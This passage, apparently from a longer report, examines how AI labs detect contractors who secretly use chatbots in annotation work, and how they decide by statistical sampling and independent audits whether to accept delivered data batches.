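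Another contractor admitted to using AI and showed Cox what they described as their termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. They said they had "needed a little boost" and had felt no joy in the job. (A further contractor, who has worked for several AI companies, admitted to sometimes choosing the worst answers on purpose, which is a different problem.)

Contractors who review other contractors' work have stricter rules. They may not use AI detectors such as GPTZero, which the document calls "not reliable", or use Grammarly or AI translation, even to write feedback. They look for repeated words, heavy use of dashes and very fast work, and the document tells them to judge the overall pattern. They also may not tell a contractor why they suspect AI, because the contractor would learn what to hide. This secrecy probably helps the reviewers, but it prevents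 an honest contractor from answering the specific reasons for suspicion.

Two of the contractors worked for Mercor. Its spokesperson told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in detecting misuse, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used them. Mercor didn't say whether it withdraws that person's earlier tasks or warns the client lab. OpenAI gave no detailed reply, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*.

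Cox's reporting is good evidence that the ban exists and that people break it. It can't show how much machine-written work reached OpenAI, because the contractors know only about the colleagues who got caught.

### How common it is

Nobody has published a measurement of this for the large data vendors, so the closest evidence comes from platforms for small online tasks. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) gave the first well-known estimate. The researchers paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk $1 to summarise a medical abstract, and trained a classifier on older human summaries and ChatGPT summaries. It labelled 33% or 46% of the 46 new summaries as AI-generated, depending on the confidence threshold. A follow-up on Prolific a few weeks later estimated about 30%. Summarising is tedious for people and easy for chatbots, so the rates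 are probably lower for other kinds of work.

By 2025, the share of participants flagged differed greatly between platforms. That summer, Xu and Malkin ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and Mechanical Turk and flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, which may mean some were working together. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research* found a rate of about 9% among 928 Prolific participants between May and July 2025, despite deterrents. A later study tested 13 companies that supply survey participants. Fewer than 1% of some 4,800 responses from 12 of them looked machine-written, but about 16% of 400 responses from the thirteenth did. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* notes that Prolific built the detection tool and funded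 the study.

All of these studies inferred AI use from the text or from typing. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) observed it directly in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with the 712,930 submissions those people made on Prolific between December 2022 and February 2026. The participants used ChatGPT for only 1% of the submissions, although 68% of them used it for at least one. Twenty-one people accounted for 64% of the 7,100 assisted submissions. Without them, the rate falls to 0.4%.

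Researchers paid for 99.6% of the assisted submissions and 99.7% of the rest. They also paid for all 60 submissions where the chat showed that the study banned AI, so people on this platform almost never lost pay for breaking the ban.

Machine-written work is probably more common in what labs buy. Sehgal and colleagues found that people used ChatGPT more on longer and better-paid tasks, and they could not observe the use of other chatbots, which most participants also used. A few people may be responsible for most of the machine-written work, which should help a lab, but the lab can find them only if each task carries its annotator's code.

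### Reading the text

The main detection methods fail in different ways:

| Method | Works on ratings? | How people evade it | Honest people it may accuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text detector | No | Reword the answer with another program | Formal writers; people who use AI to polish their own text |
| Typing and paste records | Partly | Retype the answer | People who draft in another program |
| Screen monitoring | Yes | Use a chatbot on a phone | People who look up facts |
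| Questions that chatbots answer differently | Yes | Answer those questions by hand | People with unusual tastes |
| Comparison with a model's own answers | Yes | Use an uncommon model, or mix its answers with their own | People who think like the model |

Text detectors have improved. In 2023 GPTZero identified only six of the ten ChatGPT summaries that Veselovsky and colleagues gave it as AI-written. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), GPTZero and its competitor Pangram sorted 200 human texts and 200 AI texts without a mistake. Even so, a detector that wrongly flags 1.5% of human texts would have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes on 200 of them.

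*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested the same two detectors on 642 academic abstracts. Neither flagged any abstract from 2013 to 2015, before chatbots were in use. Among recent abstracts, Pangram flagged 15% and GPTZero 9%, but some of those writers may well have used AI. When a chatbot improved the prose of an existing abstract, Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of the results and GPTZero 38% to 49%. After the researchers ran the AI versions through a "humaniser", software that rewords text to escape detection, the detectors flagged about 4% or fewer. An annotator who polishes her own answer with AI is therefore more likely to be accused than one who runs a chatbot's answer through a humaniser.

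Adding up flags for each person gives better evidence than a single flag. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 2% of an honest annotator's answers and correctly flags 60% of a chatbot user's. After 50 answers, the honest annotator can expect one flag and the chatbot user 30. The honest annotator has about a 0.3% chance of five or more flags. But this assumes that false alarms occur at random. Karr and colleagues found that detector scores rose with long words and academic vocabulary, so a detector may repeatedly flag the same honest lawyer.

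Human readers are less accurate than the detectors at spotting AI text. In the study by Isley and colleagues, admissions officers rated how likely each essay was to be AI-written. Given one AI essay and one human essay, they would have correctly picked the AI essay about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This figure is approximate because the study used the detector's verdicts as the answer key.

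### Watching the work

Typing records show whether participants typed their answers or pasted them. Xu and Malkin suspected participants of using AI if they copied a question and pasted at least ten words from elsewhere, or if they pasted at least once for every open question. A single copy or paste was weak evidence, since 31% of participants did that. Xu and Malkin also suspected anyone who admitted using AI, but nobody on Prolific did.

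Speed was a poor way to identify machine-written answers. Suspected respondents typically took about ten minutes to finish the survey and the others about six, although the difference could have been chance. OpenAI's reviewers look for very fast work, but this check will miss anyone who waits before submitting.

Blocking copy and paste can backfire. When Xu and Malkin did this on Mechanical Turk, 29% of participants gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open-ended question, and 14% left no typing record, perhaps because they had disabled the script. Blocking also removes the best evidence of pasting.

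Vendors can go further by monitoring contractors' screens. Mercor requires time-tracking software, partly to stop contractors from using AI to critique AI, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by Mint. A Mercor spokeswoman said it had caught some of them. Screen monitoring also captures private messages and work for other clients, and contractors can evade it by using AI on a phone. WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide* recommends recording only whether someone types or pastes, and never sensitive content.

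Ordinary attention checks no longer work well because chatbots answer them correctly, but questions about personal preferences can still reveal chatbot use. Xu and Malkin asked participants whom they would like to have dinner with. Of 46 suspected AI users, 16 chose a scientist, often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci, compared with one of the other 153 participants. Such questions go out of date as models change, and annotators will learn to recognise them if vendors reuse them.

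### Scoring what a person adds to the model

Ratings leave no prose to inspect, so Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, score annotators on the information they add to a chatbot's answer. The method doesn't need to know the correct answers:

1. The lab asks a model, ideally the one it suspects annotators are using, to answer the same questions.
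2. It groups the questions by the model's answer.
3. It compares an annotator's answer with a random colleague's answer to the same question, and adds a point if they match.
4. It compares her answer with the same colleague's answer to a different question in the group, and subtracts a point if they match.
5. It averages the results, giving larger groups more weight.

When there are more than two possible answers, the lab first finds which pairs of answers occur together more often than expected by chance, and counts those pairs as matches.

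Suppose the lab's model prefers answer A in each of 1,000 comparisons. Careful annotators choose A in 70% of them, and two careful annotators agree on the same comparison 80% of the time. On two different comparisons they match 58% of the time by chance (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), so each scores 0.80 − 0.58 = 0.22. An annotator who copies the model always chooses A. That matches a careful annotator's choice 70% of the time, whether the comparisons are the same or different, so the copier scores zero. Two copiers always match in both cases and also score zero, although a simple agreement rate would give them 100% and the careful pair 80%.

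The guarantee depends on how people cheat. It deters every kind of cheating only if the lab's model answers account for nearly all of the resemblance between different copiers' answers, and between a copier's answers and the truth. Zhang and colleagues found in tests that this condition usually fails, even when the lab and the copiers use the same model.

A weaker condition is enough when annotators answer some questions honestly and copy or guess the rest. After the lab accounts for the model's answers, two careful people's answers must be more alike than a copier's answers are to those of a careful person or another copier. This generally held when the lab used the same model as the copiers. Someone who forms her own view and then blends it with the chatbot's can still escape detection. The theory also assumes that questions are similar to one another, that annotators are too, and that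 careful human judgement is the standard.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 3,459 social media comments that people had labelled for hatefulness, offensiveness and toxicity, and on 10,461 comparisons of AI answers. They replaced up to 20% of the annotators with simulated chatbot copiers and added others that guessed or nearly always gave the most common answer. On the comparisons, with GPT-4 as the chatbot, the method ranked an honest annotator above a cheating one in 85% of pairs on average, against 65% to 70% for four alternatives. On the comments, it beat the best alternative by only one or two percentage points.

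The cheating was simulated with models that are now old, such as GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Newer models may be harder to separate from careful people, and Zhang and colleagues warn that the score could reward the wrong things if models far surpass human judgement. Older methods work well when few annotators copy from models, or when they copy from many different ones, because their answers then stand out from the majority. Some honest annotators scored below the average cheater, so a lab should use a low score to choose whose work to reread, and should not dismiss anyone on the score alone.

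### When to allow AI help

Whether AI help does harm depends on what the lab is buying. A lab buying preference ratings should ban it entirely. For a rubric, the lab wants the specialist's view of what matters, so it loses little if AI corrects her grammar after she has written the criteria. Help with language matters most to people working in a second language. A lab that wants them to write only in their own words should say so and accept rougher prose.

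Strict bans have drawbacks too. When Veselovsky and colleagues directly asked Prolific workers not to use AI, even the summaries that looked human kept fewer of the important keywords, perhaps because some of the better summaries written without that request had involved AI that the classifier missed. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) warns that tighter controls can change how honest participants behave. An annotator who knows that dashes arouse suspicion will avoid them, and the lab then trains its model on prose written to look human.

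If the lab allows some AI help, the annotator should briefly state for each task which tool she used, what she used it for, and whether she had already formed her own answer. She should also attach her first draft, which shows more about her contribution than a detector score can. Few people will disclose AI use if it might cost them money. In the Prolific follow-up, Veselovsky and colleagues had strong evidence that 31 workers had used AI, but only 11 of them admitted it.

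The lab should pay the full rate when annotators declare chatbot help that it permits. If it pays $90 for an unaided answer and $45 for an assisted one, an annotator who used a chatbot can earn $45 more by hiding it. When a chatbot could write most of the answer, the lab can generate the draft itself and pay people to correct it, planting errors to test whether they check carefully.

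## Deciding by sample whether to accept a batch

A lab that has vetted the annotators and looked for machine-written text still has to decide, each time a batch arrives, whether to pay for it. If a batch has 10,000 tasks at $100 each, and an inspector earning $90 an hour needs half an hour per task, reading all of it would cost $450,000, almost half the price of the data. Manufacturers had the same problem with goods they couldn't test one by one, and in the 1920s Harold Dodge and Harry Romig of Bell Telephone Laboratories worked out how to judge a whole delivery from a random part of it. Their method is called acceptance sampling. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, propose using it for annotated data. The procedure is short:

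1. Before work starts, the lab writes down what counts as a defect.
2. After the vendor has delivered the whole batch, the lab picks *n* tasks at random.
3. Inspectors read those tasks and mark each one as good or defective.
4. The lab refuses the whole batch if more than *c* tasks are defective, and otherwise accepts it.

The US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989) sorts defects by seriousness into critical, major and minor, and lets the buyer set a limit for each. In a sample of 200 tasks, a lab might allow no invented sources, up to five wrong final answers, and up to ten tasks with careless formatting.

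The lab has to draw the sample itself, because a vendor that chose the 200 tasks would choose good ones. It also has to draw it only after the vendor can no longer change the files. If reviewing a task costs $16, as in the $500,000 batch of 5,000 tasks, a vendor that knows which 200 the lab will read can review and fix just those for $3,200, instead of reviewing all 10,000 in its own batch for $160,000.

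### Good batches refused, bad batches accepted

A random sample may have a higher defect rate than the whole batch, leading the lab to reject good work, or a lower one, leading it to accept bad work. Statisticians call the chance of rejecting a good batch the producer's risk and the chance of accepting a bad one the consumer's risk.

Both depend on the batch's true defect rate, *q*. The chance that the lab accepts the batch is

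Σ C(*n*, *k*) × *q*ᵏ × (1 − *q*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, added up for *k* = 0, 1, … *c*

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* tasks out of *n*. Each term is the chance of finding exactly *k* defects. Take a sample of 200 with at most five defects allowed, and a batch in which 1% of tasks are defective. The chance of finding no defects is 0.99 multiplied by itself 200 times, or 13%. The chances of finding one, two, three, four and five are 27%, 27%, 18%, 9% and 4%. Together they make 98%, so the lab accepts this batch almost every time.

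Repeating the sum for other defect rates gives the plan's operating characteristic curve:

| True defect rate | Chance that the lab accepts the batch |
|---|---|
| 1% | 98% |
| 2% | 79% |
| 3% | 44% |
| 4% | 19% |
| 5% | 6% |

Older printed tables use an approximation that gives 7% for the last row. The formula treats each task as an independent draw, which is accurate enough when the sample is less than about a tenth of the batch. For larger samples, Klie and colleagues recommend the hypergeometric distribution, which accounts for the lab never reading the same task twice.

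Accepting or refusing a batch takes much less evidence than measuring its defect rate. Klie and colleagues calculated that when 5% of a batch of 1,000 is wrong, a sample of 100 estimates the error rate to within about 4 percentage points, and a sample of 200 to within 2.75. A lab that finds six defects in a sample of 100 tasks can be 95% confident only that the true rate is between about 2% and 13%. If the refund is proportional to the defect rate, that range puts it between about $11,000 and $63,000 on a $500,000 batch.

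### Choosing the sample and the limit

In the published datasets that Klie and colleagues examined, people mostly gave no reason for their sample sizes, and the samples were often small. The few projects that reported an error rate gave no margin of error. These are largely research datasets. Most of Klie's team worked at Apple, but their paper makes a proposal and does not describe how Apple accepts data. The client labs in the reporting on Scale and Mercor did not explain how they inspect deliveries either. The closest description is 硅星人Pro's report of labs that compare models trained with and without a batch.

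A lab can choose a plan by looking it up in standard tables or by fixing two points on the curve and solving for *n* and *c*, according to NIST's *How do you Choose a Single Sampling Plan?*, from the US standards agency. Suppose the lab wants to accept a batch with 1% defects at least 95% of the time and a batch with 5% defects at most 10% of the time. It starts with no defects allowed, finds the smallest sample that meets the second condition, and checks the first. If that fails, it allows one more defect and tries again:

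| Defects allowed | Smallest sample that stops 90% of batches with 5% defects | Chance of accepting a batch with 1% defects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 64% |
| 1 | 77 | 82% |
| 2 | 105 | 91% |
| 3 | 132 | 96% |

The search ends at 132 tasks with three defects allowed. In the top row, a lab that allows no defects reads only 45 tasks but rejects more than a third of good batches.

The standard tables come from the military standard and its civilian successor, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026). Under the usual level of inspection, a batch of 3,201 to 10,000 items requires a sample of 200, according to the trade guide *What Does AQL Mean?* The buyer chooses an acceptance quality limit, or AQL, which is the worst average defect rate it considers satisfactory. For an AQL of 1%, the tables allow up to five defects in a sample of 200.

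Buyers can easily misread the AQL as a guarantee. A plan with an AQL of 1% still accepts 79% of batches with 2% defects, because its designers wanted to avoid rejecting good ones. The Department of Defense warned that setting an AQL gives a supplier no right to deliver any defective item. A lab that finds defects in a batch it accepts can still have the vendor replace the defective items.

A sample of 200 protects the lab almost as well against a bad batch of 100,000 tasks as against one of 10,000. At half an hour per task, reading 200 costs $9,000, less than 1% of the price of the 10,000-task batch. This favours large batches, but they can mix work of different quality. If half of a batch comes from a careful team with 1% defects and half from a hurried team with 5%, the whole has 3% defects and the lab accepts it 44% of the time. If the lab splits the batch by team and reads 200 tasks from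 each half, it accepts the careful team's half 98% of the time and the hurried team's half 6% of the time. For this reason, the Department of Defense asked suppliers to form batches from items made under the same conditions at about the same time.

### When inspectors make mistakes

The curve assumes that inspectors recognise every defect and never fault a good task. Neither is likely with a legal memo or a company valuation. If inspectors miss 30% of defects, a batch with 5% defects looks as if it has 3.5%. If they also fault 2% of good tasks, a batch with 1% defects looks as if it has about 2.7%, made up of 0.7% real defects and 2% false alarms. With 200 tasks and five defects allowed, the chances of acceptance become:

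| True defect rate | No mistakes | Miss 30% of defects | Miss 30% of defects and fault 2% of good tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | over 99% | 55% |
| 3% | 44% | 75% | 18% |
| 5% | 6% | 30% | 4% |

In a sample from the best batch, wrongly faulting one good task in 50 changes the defect count more than missing almost a third of the defects, because the sample contains about 198 good tasks and only two defects. The wrongly faulted tasks add about four false defects to the one or two real ones found, and the lab wrongly refuses such a batch 45% of the time.

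Removing false alarms takes fairly little work, because a second inspector only has to reread the tasks that the first one faulted. If she confirms every real defect and clears nine out of ten false alarms, the lab accepts the batch with 1% defects about 99% of the time. But it also accepts the batch with 5% defects about 25% of the time, because nobody has found the defects that the first inspector missed. Lowering the limit from five to three compensates for those missed defects, and the lab then accepts the good batch 89% of the time and the bad one 6%.

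The second inspector must also be careful, or she may clear real defects. If both inspectors catch 70% of defects and flag 2% of good tasks, and the lab counts only the tasks that both flag, it accepts the batch with 5% defects more than 60% of the time.

To choose a limit this way, the lab has to know how often its inspectors are wrong. It can measure this by adding tasks with known defects, and tasks that several specialists have agreed are good, to the ones they review. If an inspector misses 15 of 50 planted defects, her true miss rate is probably between 18% and 45%, so the lab should repeat the exercise and pool the results. An inspector who works for the vendor also has a reason to overlook defects, so the mistakes may not be random. ISO's new edition has a separate clause on inspection errors.

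### Sampling by annotator

A few people may produce most of the bad work in a batch, as a few people produced most of the AI-assisted submissions on Prolific. Suppose 100 annotators each deliver 100 tasks, and two of them deliver only spam. The batch then contains 200 spam tasks, a 2% defect rate, and a lab that checks an ordinary sample of 200 tasks will accept it 79% of the time.

If the lab instead reads two tasks from each annotator, it still reads 200 tasks, but the sample is certain to include both spammers. It finds four defects, which is within the limit of five, but all four come from the two spammers, who each got both tasks wrong. The lab can then read ten more tasks from anyone with a defect. An annotator whose true defect rate is 1% has about a 0.4% chance of two or more defects among those ten, while someone who spams half the time has a 99% chance. The lab can refuse the two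 spammers' work and keep the rest.

Reading ten tasks from each of 20 annotators is much worse than reading 200 tasks picked at random from the whole batch. There is a 64% chance that neither spammer is among the 20 annotators, but only about a 2% chance that the random sample includes no spam. Grouping tasks by annotator does let an inspector work faster, because she gets to know each person's style. Klie and colleagues warn that their formulas need independent errors and that errors may depend on the annotator. Sampling individual tasks at random avoids most of this problem, because the formula for acceptance then holds however the defects are spread.

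Annotators' output is rarely this even. If one annotator wrote 2,000 of the 10,000 tasks with 10% defects, and 80 others wrote 100 each with 1% defects, the batch has 2.8% defects. Averaging the 81 people's rates gives only 1.1%, because the busiest annotator gets the same weight as everyone else. The lab should either sample each person in proportion to output, as the Department of Defense recommended for parts of a batch, or weight the results by output afterwards.

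All of this depends on each task carrying a permanent code for its annotator. A vendor could hide a spammer by splitting his work among ten codes, and sampling two tasks per code would then reveal less about him. To detect this, the lab needs to compare the codes with payment records.

A lab may also use detectors or other software to pick out suspicious tasks. This is a good way to find bad work, but Klie and colleagues point out that it gives a biased picture of the batch's overall quality. The lab should keep those tasks out of the random sample and deal with them separately.

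### Stopping early

When a plan samples 200 tasks and allows five defects, an inspector can stop at the sixth defect because the lab will refuse the batch regardless of the rest. If 20% of the tasks are defective, she will usually find the sixth after about 30 tasks and can skip the other 170.

Abraham Wald, a statistician, took this further with the sequential probability ratio test, which he published in full in 1947. After checking each task, the lab updates a score that compares how well the results so far fit a bad batch, with 5% defects, and a good batch, with 1%. The score starts at 1. A defect is five times as likely in the bad batch, so each defect multiplies the score by 5. A task without a defect is slightly less likely in the bad batch (95% against 99%), so each one multiplies the score by about 0.96. If the lab tolerates a 5% risk of refusing the good batch and a 10% risk of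 accepting the bad one, it accepts when the score falls to about 0.105 and refuses when it reaches 18.

The lab accepts the batch after reading 55 tasks without a defect, or 95 tasks with one defect. It rejects the batch if it finds two defects in the first nine tasks or three in the first 49. On average it reads about 80 tasks from a batch with 1% defects and about 60 from one with 5%. A fixed sample with the same risks of a wrong decision would need 132 tasks.

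Klie and colleagues simulated 1,000 inspections on each of two public datasets with known errors. Their stricter plan was designed to accept a dataset with 1% errors 99% of the time and one with 3% errors no more than 10% of the time. In CoNLL 2003, a set of news sentences with the names marked, 6.4% of the sentences contained an error. A fixed plan needed 585 sentences, while Wald's method needed 92 on average. In a set of IMDB film reviews, 2% of the labels were wrong, halfway between the plan's 1% and 3% rates. Wald's method saved much less there, needing 462 reviews on average against 682 for the fixed plan.

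If a batch is of middling quality, the score can stay between the limits for a long time. Klie and colleagues recommend stopping once the lab has read as many tasks as a fixed plan would need, and then deciding by that plan's limit. Their simulations assumed perfect inspectors, so a real lab would do somewhat worse.

The inspector has to fix the stopping rules in advance. An inspector who accepts a batch after finding no defects in 20 tasks will accept a batch with 5% defects 36% of the time. Stopping as soon as there are enough defects to reject the batch also exaggerates the defect rate. If the sixth defect turns up at task 40, the sample has 15% defects, but reading the tasks in a different order could easily have given 8%. When a refund depends on the defect rate, the inspector should finish the planned sample.

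### Tightening after failures

A lab that has just refused a vendor's batch has good reason to inspect the next one more closely. Under the Department of Defense's rules, the buyer moves to tightened inspection after refusing two of five or fewer consecutive batches, and returns to normal inspection after accepting five in a row. If it refuses five under tightened inspection, it stops taking deliveries until the supplier has fixed the cause. SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)*, a chart on a calculator site, gives the same numbers for the ISO standard. Only first submissions count, so a vendor can't restore its record by resubmitting a refused batch.

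For an AQL of 1% and a sample of 200, tightened inspection allows three defects instead of five. The lab then accepts a batch with 2% defects 43% of the time instead of 79%, and one with 3% defects 15% of the time instead of 44%. But it also rejects 14% of batches with 1% defects, so it would be unfair to inspect every vendor this strictly all the time.

A vendor that steadily delivers 3% defects has an 88% chance of triggering tightened inspection within its first five batches. At 2% defects the chance is a little under 30%, and at 1% it is about 0.2%. The rules therefore distinguish vendors by defect rate better than any single batch can, and a record pooled over weeks does so even better.

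Good suppliers get lighter inspection. The 2026 edition of the ISO standard adds skip-lot inspection, in which a buyer that trusts a supplier leaves randomly chosen batches uninspected. A data lab should be slower to offer this than a buyer of screws, since a vendor can replace its annotators within a week without telling anyone. *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1* (Vandenbemden, 2026), a column in a quality-control magazine, also reports that editors introduced errors into the new text that needed correcting. The new edition no longer prints a curve for each plan either, so a lab that copies a plan from it should check the numbers with the formula above.

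These rules were designed for a long series of deliveries, but many data projects end after three or four batches. For a single batch, the Department of Defense advised buyers to choose a plan based on the worst defect rate they are willing to risk accepting, not the AQL alone. A lab could treat a new vendor's first few batches the same way and start with a limit of three.

### What a refusal costs the vendor

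The ISO standard is meant to work partly through the "economic and psychological pressure" that refusals put on the producer. The amount of pressure depends on what happens to a refused batch.

Take the $500,000 batch again, which costs $80,000 to review properly. Suppose a full review leaves 1% defects, no review leaves 5%, and the rate rises evenly in between. The lab reads 200 tasks, allows five defects and makes no mistakes. Either the vendor refunds the whole price when the lab refuses the batch, or it does the skipped review after all and pays another $10,000 for the delay:

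| Review skipped | Defect rate | Chance of refusal | Money saved | Expected loss with full refund | Expected loss with late review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 2% | 21% | $20,000 | $105,000 | $6,300 |
| Half | 3% | 56% | $40,000 | $280,000 | $28,000 |
| All | 5% | 94% | $80,000 | $470,000 | $84,600 |

The vendor loses money by skipping any part of the review if it must give a full refund for a rejected batch. If the lab only sends the batch back, skipping the whole review is still unprofitable, but skipping a quarter of it leaves the vendor $13,700 ahead. The vendor then loses little by waiting to see whether the lab notices, so a rejection should cost it more than it saved by skipping the work.

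A vendor can also send a refused batch back unchanged. The lab has a 44% chance of accepting a batch with 3% defects, so if it draws a new sample each time, it has an 83% chance of accepting the batch within three attempts. The lab should compare the returned files with the originals and read some of the tasks that haven't changed. It can also withhold some of the defects it found. If it found 11, it might show the vendor five and see whether the vendor's own review finds the other six.

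### When experts disagree about what a defect is

The calculation assumes every task is either good or defective, but specialists often disagree about which. Suppose two analysts separately review the same 200 valuations, and one marks four as defective and the other eight. With a limit of five defects, the vendor gets paid only if the first analyst does the inspection.

The lab can reduce this by having inspectors separate what they would have done differently from what no competent specialist would defend. For example, using the wrong year's revenue is a defect, but choosing a 9% discount rate where the inspector prefers 8% is not, unless the instructions specified a rate. Inspectors should also be able to mark tasks as arguable. A second specialist should read such tasks without seeing the first one's opinion, and the lab should count one as defective only if both fault it. If many tasks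 are arguable, the requirements are probably vague, and the lab should rewrite them before it rejects any work.

Preference ratings are harder to inspect because an honest annotator can hold a minority opinion. If careful people agree on 80% of comparisons, a lab that treats every disagreement with its own inspector as a defect will mark 20% of careful ratings as defective. A vendor that wants to be paid will then learn to supply whatever that inspector likes, and the lab will pay for many ratings that reflect one person's taste.

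The lab can have people it trusts rate some of the same comparisons, measure how often they disagree with the inspector, and refuse a batch only if its disagreement rate is clearly higher. If trusted people disagree 20% of the time, a sample of 200 ratings should contain about 40 disagreements. If the lab allows up to 50, it refuses an honest batch less than 4% of the time. But if a fifth of the annotators are clicking at random, disagreement rises only to 26%, and the lab still accepts the batch about 40% of the time. To reduce that to about 1% without refusing more honest batches, the lab has to check 800 ratings and allow 180 disagreements. Checking ratings is quick, so this may be practical. Sampling by annotator also helps, because someone who clicks at random will disagree with the inspector about half the time, and the lab can detect this from far fewer ratings in one person's record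 than in the whole batch.

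## Making audits independent and hard to evade

A sampling plan catches bad batches only if the inspector wants to find defects. Several people check a batch before the lab trains on it, and many of them lose money, time or goodwill when they report a problem.

### What each checker gains by passing bad work

Suppose a vendor pays its reviewers $15 per task. A reviewer who spends 20 minutes reading each task carefully earns $45 an hour, while one who skims it in five minutes earns $180. If the careful reviewer rejects a task, she also has to explain why, and ten more minutes of writing lowers her pay to $30 an hour. Hourly pay removes this problem unless the vendor also sets a daily quota. A bonus for every defect she finds would tempt her to invent some. The vendor has little reason to fix any of this, since it has to pay someone to redo each task she rejects.

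More senior vendor staff may face similar pressure. A Mercor spokesperson told Gazetteer SF that the company ties bonuses directly to individual performance. The effect on data quality depends on whether "performance" includes defects that clients find later.

A vendor may also offer the lab a report from an outside audit firm. If the vendor chose the firm and pays its fee, a firm that writes a damning report probably won't be hired again. A firm known for leniency will attract vendors whose data might fail a stricter audit.

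The lab's own data manager can have as much reason as the vendor to accept a poor batch. Suppose she has promised 10,000 tasks for a training run that is due to start on 1 June. If she refuses the batch on 28 May, the run will start late and everybody will know why, whereas accepting it may make the model slightly worse in August, and nobody may trace that back to her. She may also have picked the vendor, so every defect she reports makes her choice look worse. This is a guess based on the managers' position, because none of the reporting on Scale or Mercor describes how labs assess them.

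### Auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from factory pollution in Gujarat, India. Highly polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996, and each plant hires and pays its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that changed this arrangement.

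Under the old system, an audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while doing one properly at a textile plant cost an estimated 40,000 rupees, so many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The 240 plants in the control group kept the old system. For the other 233, the researchers made four changes:

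1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) per plant.
3. Staff from engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings again, usually within a couple of weeks. The auditors knew the rate, but nobody announced the visits.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per plant, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

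Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked some control plants without warning. The limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors in the control group put 7% of plants above it, and the re-checks put 59% above it. The auditors had placed most plants just below the limit, where a reading attracts little attention:

| Share of particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Plant chooses the auditor | New system |
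|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings | 73% | 39% |
| Re-checks | 19% | 14% |

Across all the pollutants, auditors in the control group falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by about 80% but didn't end false reporting, as the gap between 39% and 14% shows. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from choosing more honest firms.

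The treatment plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the control group, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. Nearly all of the fall came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. The regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, mostly for extreme violations, so plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The size of the fall is uncertain because a few control plants had very high readings. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the effect shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

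The four changes were introduced together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported readings jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay helped, but this comparison was over time, not randomised. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. A reputation for leniency would stay valuable if plants still chose their auditors, even with re-checks, and without re-checks auditors could keep the higher fee and change nothing.

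Simply inspecting more often did much less. A companion report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), covers a second arm of the project that doubled government inspections from about two to four a year. Inspectors cited more violations, but pollution did not fall significantly. The report's preliminary analysis attributed this to the several steps that still separated an inspection from a penalty.

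The reform cost roughly $1,300 per plant, including the plants' spending on cleaner equipment. Duflo and colleagues followed it for only two years, and they warn that the re-checkers might eventually collude with the auditors. India's 2025 national rules adopt part of the reform by providing for random assignment of auditors, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*, which lists auditors' independence and funding among the open questions.

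These numbers may not carry over to AI labs. Re-checkers in Gujarat measured the same chimney with the same technology as the original auditor, whereas two lawyers reading the same memo may honestly disagree. The regulator could also shut a plant down, which a lab cannot do to a vendor. No published trial appears to have tested randomly assigned or re-checked auditors on AI training data.

### When more auditing means more hiding

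Some suppliers respond to audits by getting better at passing them. Terry Taylor, who studies operations at the University of California, Berkeley, gave Newswise examples from factories: software that produces two sets of reports, hidden pipes for wastewater, and managers who coach or frighten workers before auditors interview them.

*Supplier Evasion of a Buyer's Audit* (Plambeck and Taylor, 2015) models a supplier that can spend money on doing the work properly, on hiding bad work, or on both. Extra care is worth roughly *a* × (1 − *h*) × *L* to the supplier, where *a* is the chance that an audit would spot a problem, *h* is the chance that hiding defeats the audit, and *L* is the loss from failing. More auditing raises *a*, but it also makes hiding more worthwhile. If *a* rises from 30% to 40% and the supplier responds by raising *h* from 40% to 60%, then *a* × (1 − *h*) falls from 18%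 to 16%, and the supplier takes less care because care is worth less to it.

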